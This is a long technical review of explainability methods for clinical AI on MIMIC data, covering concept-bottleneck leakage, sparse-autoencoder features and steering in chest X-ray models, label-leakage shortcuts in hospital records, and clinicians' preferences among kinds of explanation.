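Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true findings. If the best possible predictor using the true findings is right 80% of the time and the model is right 84% of the time, the leakage is 0.04. But a model can score zero and still have leakage. For example, a model that loses six points by misjudging findings and regains five through leakage would be right 79% of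 the time, so its score would be zero.

Another check uses only findings that should be irrelevant. If a model's scores for piercings and old fractures predict pneumonia better than the actual piercings and fractures do, the scores must contain other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this check to the whole list of findings, adding them in order from least to most relevant. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate this extra information directly, but they validated their measure mainly on synthetic data.

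One simple remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as a hard bottleneck. In the example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the marker disappears. Rounding also removes legitimate information about uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

A score that doesn't leak may still come from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post hoc explanations to trace concept scores back to the input and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. Those explanations may be unfaithful, so a better test would be to cover the heart and check whether the "enlarged heart" score changes.

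### Searching a trained model for features

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of findings. It works on a trained model, which might represent one X-ray internally as 768 numbers. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or feature, has a single meaning.

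1. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, $h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. ReLU switches off features with negative values.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activity, $\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each active feature adds its own direction, multiplied by its activation.
3. Training adjusts both parts to lower the loss,

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

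The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (1.2, 1.7), and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activity exactly, with activations of 1.2 and 1.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.29. The third feature alone, with an activation of 2, gives (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2, for a total loss of 0.21. Because this loss is lower, training favors using the single feature, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.1).

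### How many features have accurate names?

The autoencoder gives each feature a number, and someone has to work out what the feature means. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues did this for SAE-Rad, an early system trained on 239,931 MIMIC-CXR images (*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, 2024). SAE-Rad has 49,152 features, about 14 of which are active for an average X-ray. For each feature, the team took the ten X-rays that activated it most and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, what the radiology reports for those X-rays had in common.

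In a published example, Claude counted seven reports with an enlarged heart and five with an abnormal aorta. It named the feature after both findings, although two of the reports mentioned neither. Abdulaal and colleagues don't say how many of the names also fit new X-rays.

In SAE-Rad, Claude writes full reports from the names of the active features. These reports scored 37.2 for factual accuracy, compared with 36.9 for CheXagent and 50.4 for MAIRA-2, a larger model from Microsoft, so the names must be roughly right fairly often. But Claude also received the reason for the X-ray and any earlier reports, which raised the score from 32.7 to 38.5 in a test on 60 X-rays. A sentence in the generated report may have come from that text rather than from any feature, which undermines the paper's claim that SAE-Rad is verifiably faithful to the image network.

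*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tests whether a feature's name predicts when the feature is active. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activity of MAIRA-2 for 158,555 MIMIC-CXR samples. GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples, then used the name to guess whether the feature was active in up to 200 new examples. Only 288 names (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5.

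Bouzid and colleagues treat an F1 of 0.5 as chance, but always guessing "active" gives 0.67 when half the examples are active, so even 0.75 is a modest standard. The best names were specific, such as the presence of surgical clips, while many of the worst were vague phrases about comparing images. Some failures may come from GPT-4o, which received only text and could not easily name a visual pattern that reports rarely mention.

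In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches by predicting five findings from discovered features. They used transcoders, which are autoencoders that take one set of numbers and reconstruct another. From 205,845 MIMIC-CXR training images they obtained 1.5 million candidate features and kept about 5,000 (0.3%) as interpretable. None of these has a written name yet, and evaluation by radiologists is still planned. They report an average accuracy of 0.88 for the original classifier but give no figure for the version built on features.

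A bigger problem is that the transcoders' input includes the radiologist's report as well as the X-ray, and the training labels come from the same report. A feature could predict the label "pleural effusion" by responding to those words in the report. If the test also included reports, good accuracy would be weak evidence that the features detect findings in the X-rays. The model also couldn't rely on this shortcut for a new X-ray, which has no report yet.

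### Does changing a feature have the expected effect?

A doctor can tell from an accurate name when a feature is active. To learn how the feature affects the model's output, researchers change its activation and rerun the model, which is called steering.

Abdulaal and colleagues tested two SAE-Rad features, one named for a pacemaker and the other for an enlarged heart. They raised or lowered each feature's activation and used an image generator to produce an X-ray from the altered values. The pacemaker appeared and disappeared as expected. The results support both names, but the team chose which features to test and showed an effect only on generated X-rays, not on diagnoses. Tang and colleagues report no such test for CXR-LanIC.

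Bouzid and colleagues steered 67 features of MAIRA-2 on 7,906 X-rays, choosing features that would give the method its best chance. They added a feature's direction to the model's activity throughout the report, and GPT-4o judged what changed. For the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. About 35% of reports didn't change at all, and most features caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Strengthening a feature named for telephoning urgent results added a collapsed lung and extra fluid to one report, but no mention of a telephone call.

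These failures don't prove that the names are wrong. Forcing a feature on everywhere is a crude test, and forcing on a fluid feature can add little to a report that already describes fluid. Switching a feature off where it was active is a better test of whether it contributed to a particular report.

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features by their effects instead of their names. They studied three vision-language models on MIMIC-CXR, using autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer. In RadVLM, their main model, 77% to 85% of the features in the four steered layers never became active. For each of about 500 candidate features per layer, they set the feature to zero, had the model rewrite 100 reports, and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic scoring model. The final system switched off features that had caused errors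 and doubled those that had prevented them. The table gives RadVLM's clinically significant errors on the 3,314 test X-rays.

| Error | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

The average GREEN score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% even though the model made 635 more errors. GREEN divides the number of correct findings by correct findings plus errors. A report with two correct findings and two missed ones scores 0.50. If steering recovers one of the missed findings and adds a false one, the report still has two errors but scores 0.60. On a second dataset, IU-Xray, total errors fell by 713.

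The features clearly affect the reports, but their effects are hard to predict from the text that activates them. One feature responded most strongly to phrases about fluid next to a partly collapsed lung. Removing it led to nine fewer missed findings and 14 more false ones per 100 reports, although it should presumably have made the model mention fluid and collapse less often. Some of this could be chance, given 500 candidates and only 100 reports. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trust the measured effect over the activating text and don't give their features clinical names, although they write in their conclusion that every edit maps to a named feature.

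### Does the remainder matter?

An autoencoder never reconstructs its input $x$ perfectly, so a list of its features leaves out the error, $x - \hat x$. SAE-Rad's features account for 84.3% of the variation in the image network's output. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a much closer fit for MedGemma, with 0.54% of the variance unexplained.

A small remainder can still change a prediction. In the two-number example, the remainder was (0, 0.1), and its squared length was about 0.2% of the original's. If the model's last layer multiplies the second number by 20, the remainder adds 2 to the score, which is enough to raise a probability from 0.27 to 0.73.

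Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran into this problem. Their reconstructions point in nearly the same direction as the original activity, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 in the later steered layers, but this implies a remainder about a quarter as long as the original. When they blended the edited reconstruction into the model at a strength of 0.25 or more, the reports got sharply worse. They therefore kept the original activity and added only the change caused by the edit, so the remainder stays in the model but is still unexplained.

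*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) measured how much performance is lost when a simple classifier uses only sparse autoencoder features instead of the full internal activity of a model of coded health records. On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.914 to 0.836. On eICU, another intensive care dataset, the gap was only 0.009. For medical images, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of performance on later tasks.

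How much the remainder affects predictions therefore has to be measured for each model and task. For a single patient, software could run the prediction with and without the remainder and add the difference to the explanation as a line labelled "unexplained".

### Do these methods cover clinical notes?

Of the four chest X-ray studies, only the one on MAIRA-2 explains a model that reads clinical text about the patient. MAIRA-2's input can include the reason for the X-ray and the previous radiology report, but not nursing notes, blood tests or vital signs. A feature named "pleural effusion" might be active because the current X-ray shows fluid or because the previous report mentioned it. GPT-4o's scores can't show which, but rerunning MAIRA-2 without the previous report could.

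*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a language model that reads clinical notes, and uses the resulting concepts to guide further training. *Glyph* (2026) covers more types of hospital data, combining features from images, reports and laboratory results in a single list, but it extracts them from each modality's embedding separately. Interactions between findings such as a hazy lung and a fever arise only after the modalities are fused, so explaining them would require an autoencoder trained on the fused activations.

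## Which shortcuts in hospital records should an explanation expose?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not sound evidence for the diagnosis or outcome. Hospital records contain many, because the staff who treat a patient also write the notes, order the tests and supply the text that becomes the labels. Some shortcuts stop working once a hospital installs the model, because the cue doesn't exist yet when the model has to predict. Others still work, but only reflect what doctors already suspected.

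### When the model receives the report behind its labels

The labels for MIMIC's X-rays usually come from the radiologists' reports, so a model that receives the same report can find the answer in the text. For example, Zadid, Sultana and colleagues (2026) trained CXR-CMFA to sort MIMIC-CXR images into normal and abnormal. They labelled an X-ray normal if the report's impression, the radiologist's closing summary, contained a phrase such as "no acute finding". Otherwise, any of 17 words, such as "effusion" or "pneumonia", made it abnormal. The model then received the same report, converted into scores for 128 words and word pairs.

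The AUROC was 0.766 with the whole X-ray alone and 0.991 with the report added. Zadid and colleagues credit the gain to their fusion design, but simply joining the numbers that represent the report to those that represent the image also gave 0.991. They did not test the report alone. They attribute the low number of false alarms (4 among 984 normal X-rays) to the model's response to negation phrases in the report, but those phrases are also why the X-rays were labelled normal.

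The paper recommends the model for screening, which normally happens before a radiologist writes a report. It also proposes adding Grad-CAM heatmaps, which could look convincing even though the report supplies most of the accuracy. The model's internal weights for image and text could also mislead, because the model uses the report to modify the image features before weighting them. Word attributions would probably highlight words like "effusion", which would look sensible to a doctor who didn't know where the labels came from. Removing the report from the input would expose the model's reliance on it.

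Deleting the telltale words doesn't remove the shortcut. Shahid and Iqbal (2026) tested this in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, using 15,000 examinations from ReXGradient-160K, another public X-ray dataset. They predicted five findings and kept the main report separate from the indication, which is the reason for the X-ray that doctors write down beforehand.

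| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two X-ray images | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Report | 0.979 |
| Report, with the findings' names and synonyms masked | 0.973 |
| Two images and report | 0.953 |

A report with its diagnostic terms masked still describes where the abnormality is, how severe it is and whether it has changed. Masking with placeholders can also add a clue to the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), classifiers identified the diagnosis from 49.1% of the original case summaries, 52.5% when a placeholder replaced the diagnostic terms, and 49.5% when the terms were deleted. The number and position of the placeholders probably revealed how often and where the text had named the diagnosis.

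The indication is a fairer input. Jacenków, O'Neil and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs*, used it to predict 14 findings on MIMIC-CXR. The average AUROC was 0.738 from the X-ray alone, 0.711 from the indication alone and 0.806 from both. To check whether the combined model used the text, they changed the indication. The AUROC fell to 0.751 with a blank indication and to 0.691 with another patient's, so the wrong text did more harm than no text. Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, also add indications, medical history and vital signs to the X-rays.

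Even the indication, the doctor's stated reason for requesting an X-ray, can reveal the diagnosis. In the study by Jacenków and colleagues, a model predicted pneumothorax better from the indication than from the X-ray (0.865 against 0.783). Many of the patients with pneumothorax probably already had a chest drain, and the doctor had requested the X-ray to check on it.

### Information from after the prediction

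*THCM-CAL* (2025), like the model of Hooman and colleagues, leaves out discharge summaries when it predicts diagnosis codes on MIMIC, because the summaries would reveal the diagnoses.

The codes cause a similar problem when researchers use them as inputs, because hospitals finalise them after discharge. Ramadan and Liu (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, develops septic shock from appendicitis, and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. On the first day, the record contains only the pain, but a model that receives all the codes already has those for the shock and the arrest. Ramadan and Liu reviewed the literature and found that researchers commonly use codes this way.

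*LeakBench* (2026) lists other inputs in MIMIC-IV that leak information, including procedures, length of stay and laboratory results from the whole stay. For a prediction made 24 hours after admission, it allows only each patient's earliest laboratory values up to that point. It draws on a result in which adding all the leaking variables raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444.

The time window also matters. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* predicts death from the final 48 hours of an intensive care stay, and acknowledges that this is easier than early warning. A model that uses the first 48 hours has a much harder task, although "48 hours of data" describes both inputs.

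Word attributions help expose shortcuts. If "cardiac arrest" ranks highest for a first-day prediction, a reviewer will check when staff recorded it. Subtler phrases can pass a date filter because progress notes often discuss discharge plans before the patient leaves. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) therefore uses interpretability methods to check a model's inputs both before and after training.

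Sometimes a label comes from the wrong admission. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) found that a published set of labels for MIMIC X-rays took each patient's labels from the codes of a single admission. Using the codes from each X-ray's own admission changed at least one of the eight labels for 36.8% of the images. In the same set, the "lung cancer" label matched cancer of any organ, and only 14.4% of the patients with that label had a cancer that began in the lung or its airways.

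A model trained on this label might learn to recognise the port used to give patients chemotherapy. If a heatmap then highlighted the port, the problem would lie with the label rather than the heatmap.

### What the staff already suspected

A model can also learn from which tests and treatments the staff chose. One model may predict stroke from whether a patient had a head scan, and another may have used the fact that heights and weights were missing.

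Excluding information recorded after the time of prediction doesn't remove these cues. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that researchers must also consider how often a model predicts, from whose perspective, and to whom the prediction applies. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at hour 10 and a model predicts sepsis at hour 12, partly because of the order. The order was already in the record, so the model used no future information. The prediction might help a manager plan beds, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

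If the order is in a table or a note, an attribution method can identify it, and an analyst can remove it and rerun the model. This is harder when the X-ray itself shows what the staff suspected. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, cite two earlier examples. One model detected pneumothorax well partly because many of the patients already had chest drains. Another detected hip fractures no better than chance once researchers controlled for factors such as the type of scanner.

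### Comparing patients with similar histories

Wang and colleagues tested how much X-ray models gain from information that a doctor could already have. They trained text classifiers to predict the labels of each MIMIC-CXR image from the discharge summaries of the patient's earlier admissions. The output is a pre-test probability, an estimate of how likely a finding is before anyone takes the X-ray. These classifiers had AUROCs between 0.566 and 0.765 for 13 findings.

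The team then trained an ordinary image network and scored it in two further ways on the test set of 20,770 images. In the matched test, they paired each X-ray that showed the finding with one that didn't and had almost the same pre-test probability. In the reweighted test, they kept every image but gave each a weight of

$$w(y,c) = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y \mid C=c)}$$

where $Y$ is the label and $C$ is the pre-test probability. Suppose 10% of all X-rays show fluid, but one patient's history implies 40%. If her X-ray shows fluid, its weight is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If it doesn't, the weight is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Surprising results therefore count for more, and across the whole reweighted set the history no longer predicts the label.

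| Finding | Earlier summaries only | X-ray, all images | X-ray, reweighted | X-ray, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 0.745 | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Fluid in the lung | 0.751 | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.701 | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Consolidation | 0.633 | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.641 |

Matching lowered the AUROC significantly for all 13 findings. Reweighting lowered it by between 0.003 and 0.060, and the fall was significant for six.

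Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may rely on irrelevant visual cues that correlate with a patient's history, or patients with a high pre-test probability but no finding may have X-rays that really are harder to read. They say their analysis doesn't link the pre-test probabilities to any specific visual feature.

The matched result probably overstates the problem. The AUROC was 0.802 among patients whose earlier summaries mentioned consolidation and 0.828 among the others. Both figures should have been much lower if the network depended heavily on history. The matching method may explain why the matched figure is only 0.641. All X-rays from one admission share the same earlier summaries, and therefore the same pre-test probability. The method can easily pair an X-ray that shows consolidation with one taken of the same patient a day later that doesn't, and such images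 are hard to tell apart with or without a shortcut.

The reweighted figures seem a fairer guide, and they suggest that the network gains only a little from inferring a patient's recorded history. But they depend on the text classifier, and a weak one would miss some of the effect. Both tests control only for history, so either could miss a shortcut such as the "lying down" marker on the invented patient's X-ray, which reflects how ill she is now.

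### Does a heatmap on a pacemaker warn the doctor?

Some shortcuts are visible objects, so a heatmap might reveal them. Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) make this claim in *Cross-modal triage network* for a model that sorts MIMIC-CXR images into four levels of urgency and detects 14 findings. The model receives an X-ray and the text of its indication. The text determines how much attention goes to each square of an 8 by 8 grid, and the heatmap shows this attention.

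Mittal, a radiologist, graded 116 of these heatmaps. She rated 54.3% as acceptable and gave 26.7% (31 heatmaps) the lowest grade, mostly because they highlighted hardware such as pacemaker leads. Ghulam and colleagues see a safety benefit in making such errors visible. If the model labels a case urgent and the heatmap highlights a pacemaker lead, the doctor can see that an irrelevant feature influenced the prediction.

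This works only if attention shows what the model used, which the paper's results give reason to doubt. The table shows agreement with the urgency labels, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the average AUROC for the 14 findings.

| Model | Kappa, urgency | AUROC, findings |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.449 | 0.741 |
| Text only | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-ray and text | 0.934 | 0.997 |

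A model that never receives the X-ray does as well as the full one. In the full model, the text also goes directly to the final layers, bypassing the attention step, so the prediction could come almost entirely from the text regardless of what the attention highlights. If so, a heatmap on a pacemaker would wrongly suggest that the model relied on it, and a heatmap on the pneumonia would be worse because it would falsely reassure the doctor that the model had used the X-ray.

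Attention on hardware isn't necessarily a mistake either. "Support devices" is one of the 14 findings, and a badly placed device makes a case urgent under the team's labelling rules. The model produces a single heatmap for all its outputs, so a doctor can't tell which outputs the pacemaker affected. Covering the pacemaker and rerunning the model would be more informative, as would comparing error rates between cases where the heatmap highlights hardware and cases where it doesn't.

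The text-only result of 0.999 is also suspiciously high. It is higher than Shahid and Iqbal achieved with complete reports. Jacenków and colleagues got 0.711 from indications for 14 findings on the same dataset. *Using Multi-modal Data for Improving Generalizability and Explainability of Disease Classification* (2022) reports 0.867 from indications on the easier task of telling apart normal X-rays, heart failure and pneumonia. Ghulam and colleagues chose the indication to avoid leakage, and they attribute their result to suspected diagnoses in the requests. I think it more likely that parts of the reports ended up in the text, but nobody has confirmed this.

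High scores against such labels are also weak evidence that a model can predict urgency. On 100 cases, the radiologist's agreement was only 0.14 with the model and 0.10 with the labels, and neither was clearly better than chance.

### Race, sex and age

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers wrongly labelled patients in some under-served groups, including Black patients, as healthy more often than other patients. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that image networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. This ability may not explain the labelling errors, because a network that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it for a diagnosis.

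A network can also underdiagnose some groups more than others without inferring who belongs to them. Wang and colleagues chose one alarm threshold for all patients so that 95% of those without an enlarged heart got no alarm. The network then detected 40% of enlarged hearts in the quarter of patients with the highest pre-test probability, but only 7% in the lowest quarter. A group with a lower average risk, such as younger patients, could therefore have a larger share of its disease missed.

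More recent evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found persistent demographic biases in vision-language models. In the triage study, agreement with the urgency labels (kappa) ranged from 0.87 for Hispanic patients to 0.96 for Asian patients, who accounted for only 68 cases. These scores offer limited reassurance because kappa doesn't separate missed disease from false alarms, and the labels could be predicted from text alone. A better test would count missed diagnoses in each group, using labels from radiologists who had looked at the images.

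A heatmap is unlikely to show whether a model uses race or age as a shortcut, because the signs of either may be spread across the whole X-ray. Removing the X-ray doesn't show this either, because that also removes the evidence of disease.

### Which method finds which shortcut?

A matched test set here means one in which patients with and without the diagnosis are alike in the suspected cue.

| Shortcut | Heatmap | Word attribution | Modality ablation | Matched test set |
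|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report behind the labels | No | Only if the reader knows where the labels came from | Yes | No; it needs labels made from the images |
| Codes or notes from after the prediction | No | Often | Shows reliance, but not that the timing is wrong | No; it needs a check of the dates |
| Tests and treatments | Only visible devices, if the heatmap is faithful | Often, if the notes mention them | Partly | Yes |
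| History inferred from the X-ray | Rarely | No | No | Yes, but not which visual cue |
| Race, sex or age inferred from the X-ray | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |

To build a matched set, a researcher must first suspect a cue and have a record of it for every patient. MIMIC lists age and sex, but a researcher who suspects chest drains may have to mark them by hand on thousands of X-rays. Even unreliable heatmaps can help researchers decide which cues to suspect, because a few heatmaps that highlight drains would be a good reason to start marking them.

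## What do clinicians want from an explanation?

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto what they would need to know about the predictions of a model planned for use there. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were still in training. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm warning that a patient they hadn't been worried about would have a cardiac arrest within minutes. The emergency doctors imagined a patient who looked well but had a high risk score.

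Most of all, the clinicians wanted to know which variables had produced the warning, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and decide whether to return to the bedside, order a test or intervene. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They didn't expect a perfect model, and would accept a weaker one if they knew where and why it failed.

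Most of the ten people interviewed already knew something about machine learning, and all of them worked at a children's hospital, whereas most MIMIC patients are adults. The interviews are useful for identifying clinicians' needs, but not for estimating how common each need is.

### Which explanations do they prefer?

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) is the study closest to MIMIC. It compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention, three similar patients, and a written list of reasons for and against the prediction. Of the 32 clinicians who saw them, 78% of whom were nurses, fifteen preferred the written list and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and several participants complained that it highlighted words like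 "of" and "with".

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians in Chicago and Wisconsin. The model being explained predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five high-risk cases, participants saw an attribution from integrated gradients, a counterfactual (changes to the measurements that would bring the risk below a threshold) and a rule (conditions that are enough to keep the risk above that threshold).

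Participants rated how much they agreed that each explanation increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. Agreement was slightly higher for attributions (0.54) than for counterfactuals (0.37) or rules (0.30). When participants rated each type overall at the end, the differences in trust were no longer significant. Attributions also led participants to change their own ranking of the most important measurements more often. But attributions gave them more measurements to consider, 5.6 on average, including all those in the other two explanations, which averaged 3.8 measurements or conditions.

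*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to rate explanations of predictions about whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP scores as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their assessments. Emergency doctors chose SHAP in 44% and a small decision tree in 36%. One of them liked that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use.

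For images, Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students (15% were students). Of these, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation, and no explanation, from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the average ratings.

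| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

A box with a report scored highest on all four questions, while the heatmap scored lower than giving no explanation on three of them. These ratings compare forms of display, using examples that Wagner and Schlippe assembled from several datasets and systems. They found no published system that produces one of the eight kinds, a box with a chatbot.

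### Checking a prediction against the record

Suppose a model gives the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia a high risk of death, and her doctor disagrees. The explanation lists an oxygen level of 82% at hour 30 as the main reason. The doctor looks at the chart, finds that the sensor had slipped off, and ignores the warning. That is sensible if the model relied on the reading. But if it relied on her rising breathing rate, the doctor has dismissed a valid warning because the explanation gave the wrong reason for it.

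An attribution for the individual patient that links each item to its place in the record could meet this need, but only if it is faithful. Faithfulness matters less if the doctor only wants to find the important facts quickly. One participant in Hou and Wang's study approved of the highlighting on "intubated" and "unresponsive". Those words are worth seeing whether or not the model used them, and a simple search for alarming terms would also find them.

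Clinicians disagree about how much an explanation should show. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 participants preferred a few top measurements to a full list, while Hou and Wang's participants leaned towards more information. A short list with a line for the combined effect of everything else would be readable and still show how much it leaves out.

The doctors in Toronto also wanted to know what information the model had not received, such as part of a patient's history. A statement like "this model uses radiology reports but no nursing notes" would be enough. Developers can write it accurately without any attribution method because it describes the model's inputs.

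### Knowing when the model is unreliable

The Toronto doctors regarded a confidence score as a kind of explanation. Some suggested that the system should alert staff only when it was very certain, because they already receive so many alarms that they stop responding. A participant in Hou and Wang's study also thought that adding confidence levels would make the system much more trustworthy.

A confidence score needs to be calibrated, but it doesn't need to be faithful in the sense of showing which inputs mattered. If it is calibrated, about 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.40 die. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee this. Calibration across all patients isn't enough either, because it can hide errors in subgroups. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.40 for equal numbers of planned surgery patients, whose true death rate is 20%, and emergency patients, whose true rate is 60%. The prediction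 matches the average but is too high for planned surgery and too low for emergencies.

Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty in the data, such as noisy or missing measurements. A doctor can do something about missing data, so it would help to tell her that the predicted risk is uncertain because nobody has measured lactate. The software could check this by trying plausible lactate values and seeing how much the prediction changes.

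### Seeing change over time

Intensive care doctors wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. Brown and colleagues came close to showing this by drawing attributions as bars along a chart of each measurement. In their example, the patient's inhaled oxygen concentration at hour 25.8 had an attribution 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The chart shows doctors when a measurement mattered to the prediction, but not how many percentage points it added to the risk.

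A high score also doesn't show that the model responded to a change. The baseline was the median of 100 training patients, so a heart rate of 120 could get a high score even if it had been 120 all day. To find out whether a rise affected the prediction, the analyst could use the patient's earlier values as the baseline, or replace the earlier readings with 120 and rerun the model.

A display must be faithful to the model if it is meant to show that a change drove the prediction. An ordinary chart, which doesn't describe the model, is enough if the doctor only needs to see that the heart rate has climbed.

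### Deciding what to do next

The doctors in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study wanted explanations they could act on. An explanation can be correct without helping a doctor decide what to do. Their example is age, which may be an important variable but doesn't help if the next step is the same at every age.

Counterfactuals are risky to act on, although they seem ideal because they describe what would have to change. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the predicted risk would fall below the threshold if the patient had a slower heart rate, slower breathing and higher blood pressure, and were given a lower concentration of oxygen. This explanation is faithful, since the model does give the altered record a lower score. But the model has learned that patients on a lot of oxygen tend to be very ill, so turning down the oxygen would lower the patient's predicted risk and could harm her.

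Choosing a treatment requires evidence about what the treatment does to patients. A model trained to predict death doesn't provide that evidence, even when the explanation of its prediction is faithful. The clinicians seem to have been wary of counterfactuals too, as 15 of their 23 written comments on them were negative.

An explanation can also show similar patients. Some of the Toronto doctors were curious about what staff had done in such cases and how they turned out, but found this unappealing when time was short. The cases don't have to be faithful to the model if they are presented as evidence about patients, but they do have to be selected fairly. Hou and Wang's software only retrieved patients who had the outcome that the model predicted. If the model predicted death, all three similar patients had died, even if most similar patients in the data had survived. In their survey, similar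 patients increased trust more than either kind of highlighting, which is worrying given how the software chose them.

How useful an explanation is also depends on the clinician's job. In the study by Brown and colleagues, physicians rated the explanations as more important after seeing them (1.89, up from 1.50), while the nurses' average rating stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is less likely to change.

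### Justifying a decision to others

Written reasons for a prediction suit communication best. Hou and Wang's participants said that these reasons could help staff talk to patients and to each other. A nurse or doctor could pass the text to a colleague, much like a nursing note.

GPT-4, a general language model, wrote the text, not the model that made the prediction. It received the patient's note and the predicted outcome and had to give the top three reasons for and against that outcome. It would have received the same information if any other model had made the same prediction, so the text may be a decent summary of the case, but it isn't evidence of why the first model predicted death.

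Whether that matters depends on what the doctor says. "I ordered a scan because her oxygen was falling and her breathing was faster" is a medical justification, and a colleague can check it against the chart. "The model flagged her because her oxygen was falling" is a claim about the model and needs a faithful explanation. (What the law requires a hospital to explain is a separate question.)

### Intensive care staff, radiologists and those who approve a system

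Intensive care staff have the least time to read explanations. Two of the clinicians in Pavia, neither from intensive care, talked through the cases, and each spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on a decision tree. Even 17 seconds is a long time when an alarm warns of an imminent cardiac arrest. A doctor responding to that alarm can probably use at most two or three changes in the vital signs and a confidence score, with longer explanations available later. Several of Hou and Wang's participants wanted explanations to cover measurements as well as notes.

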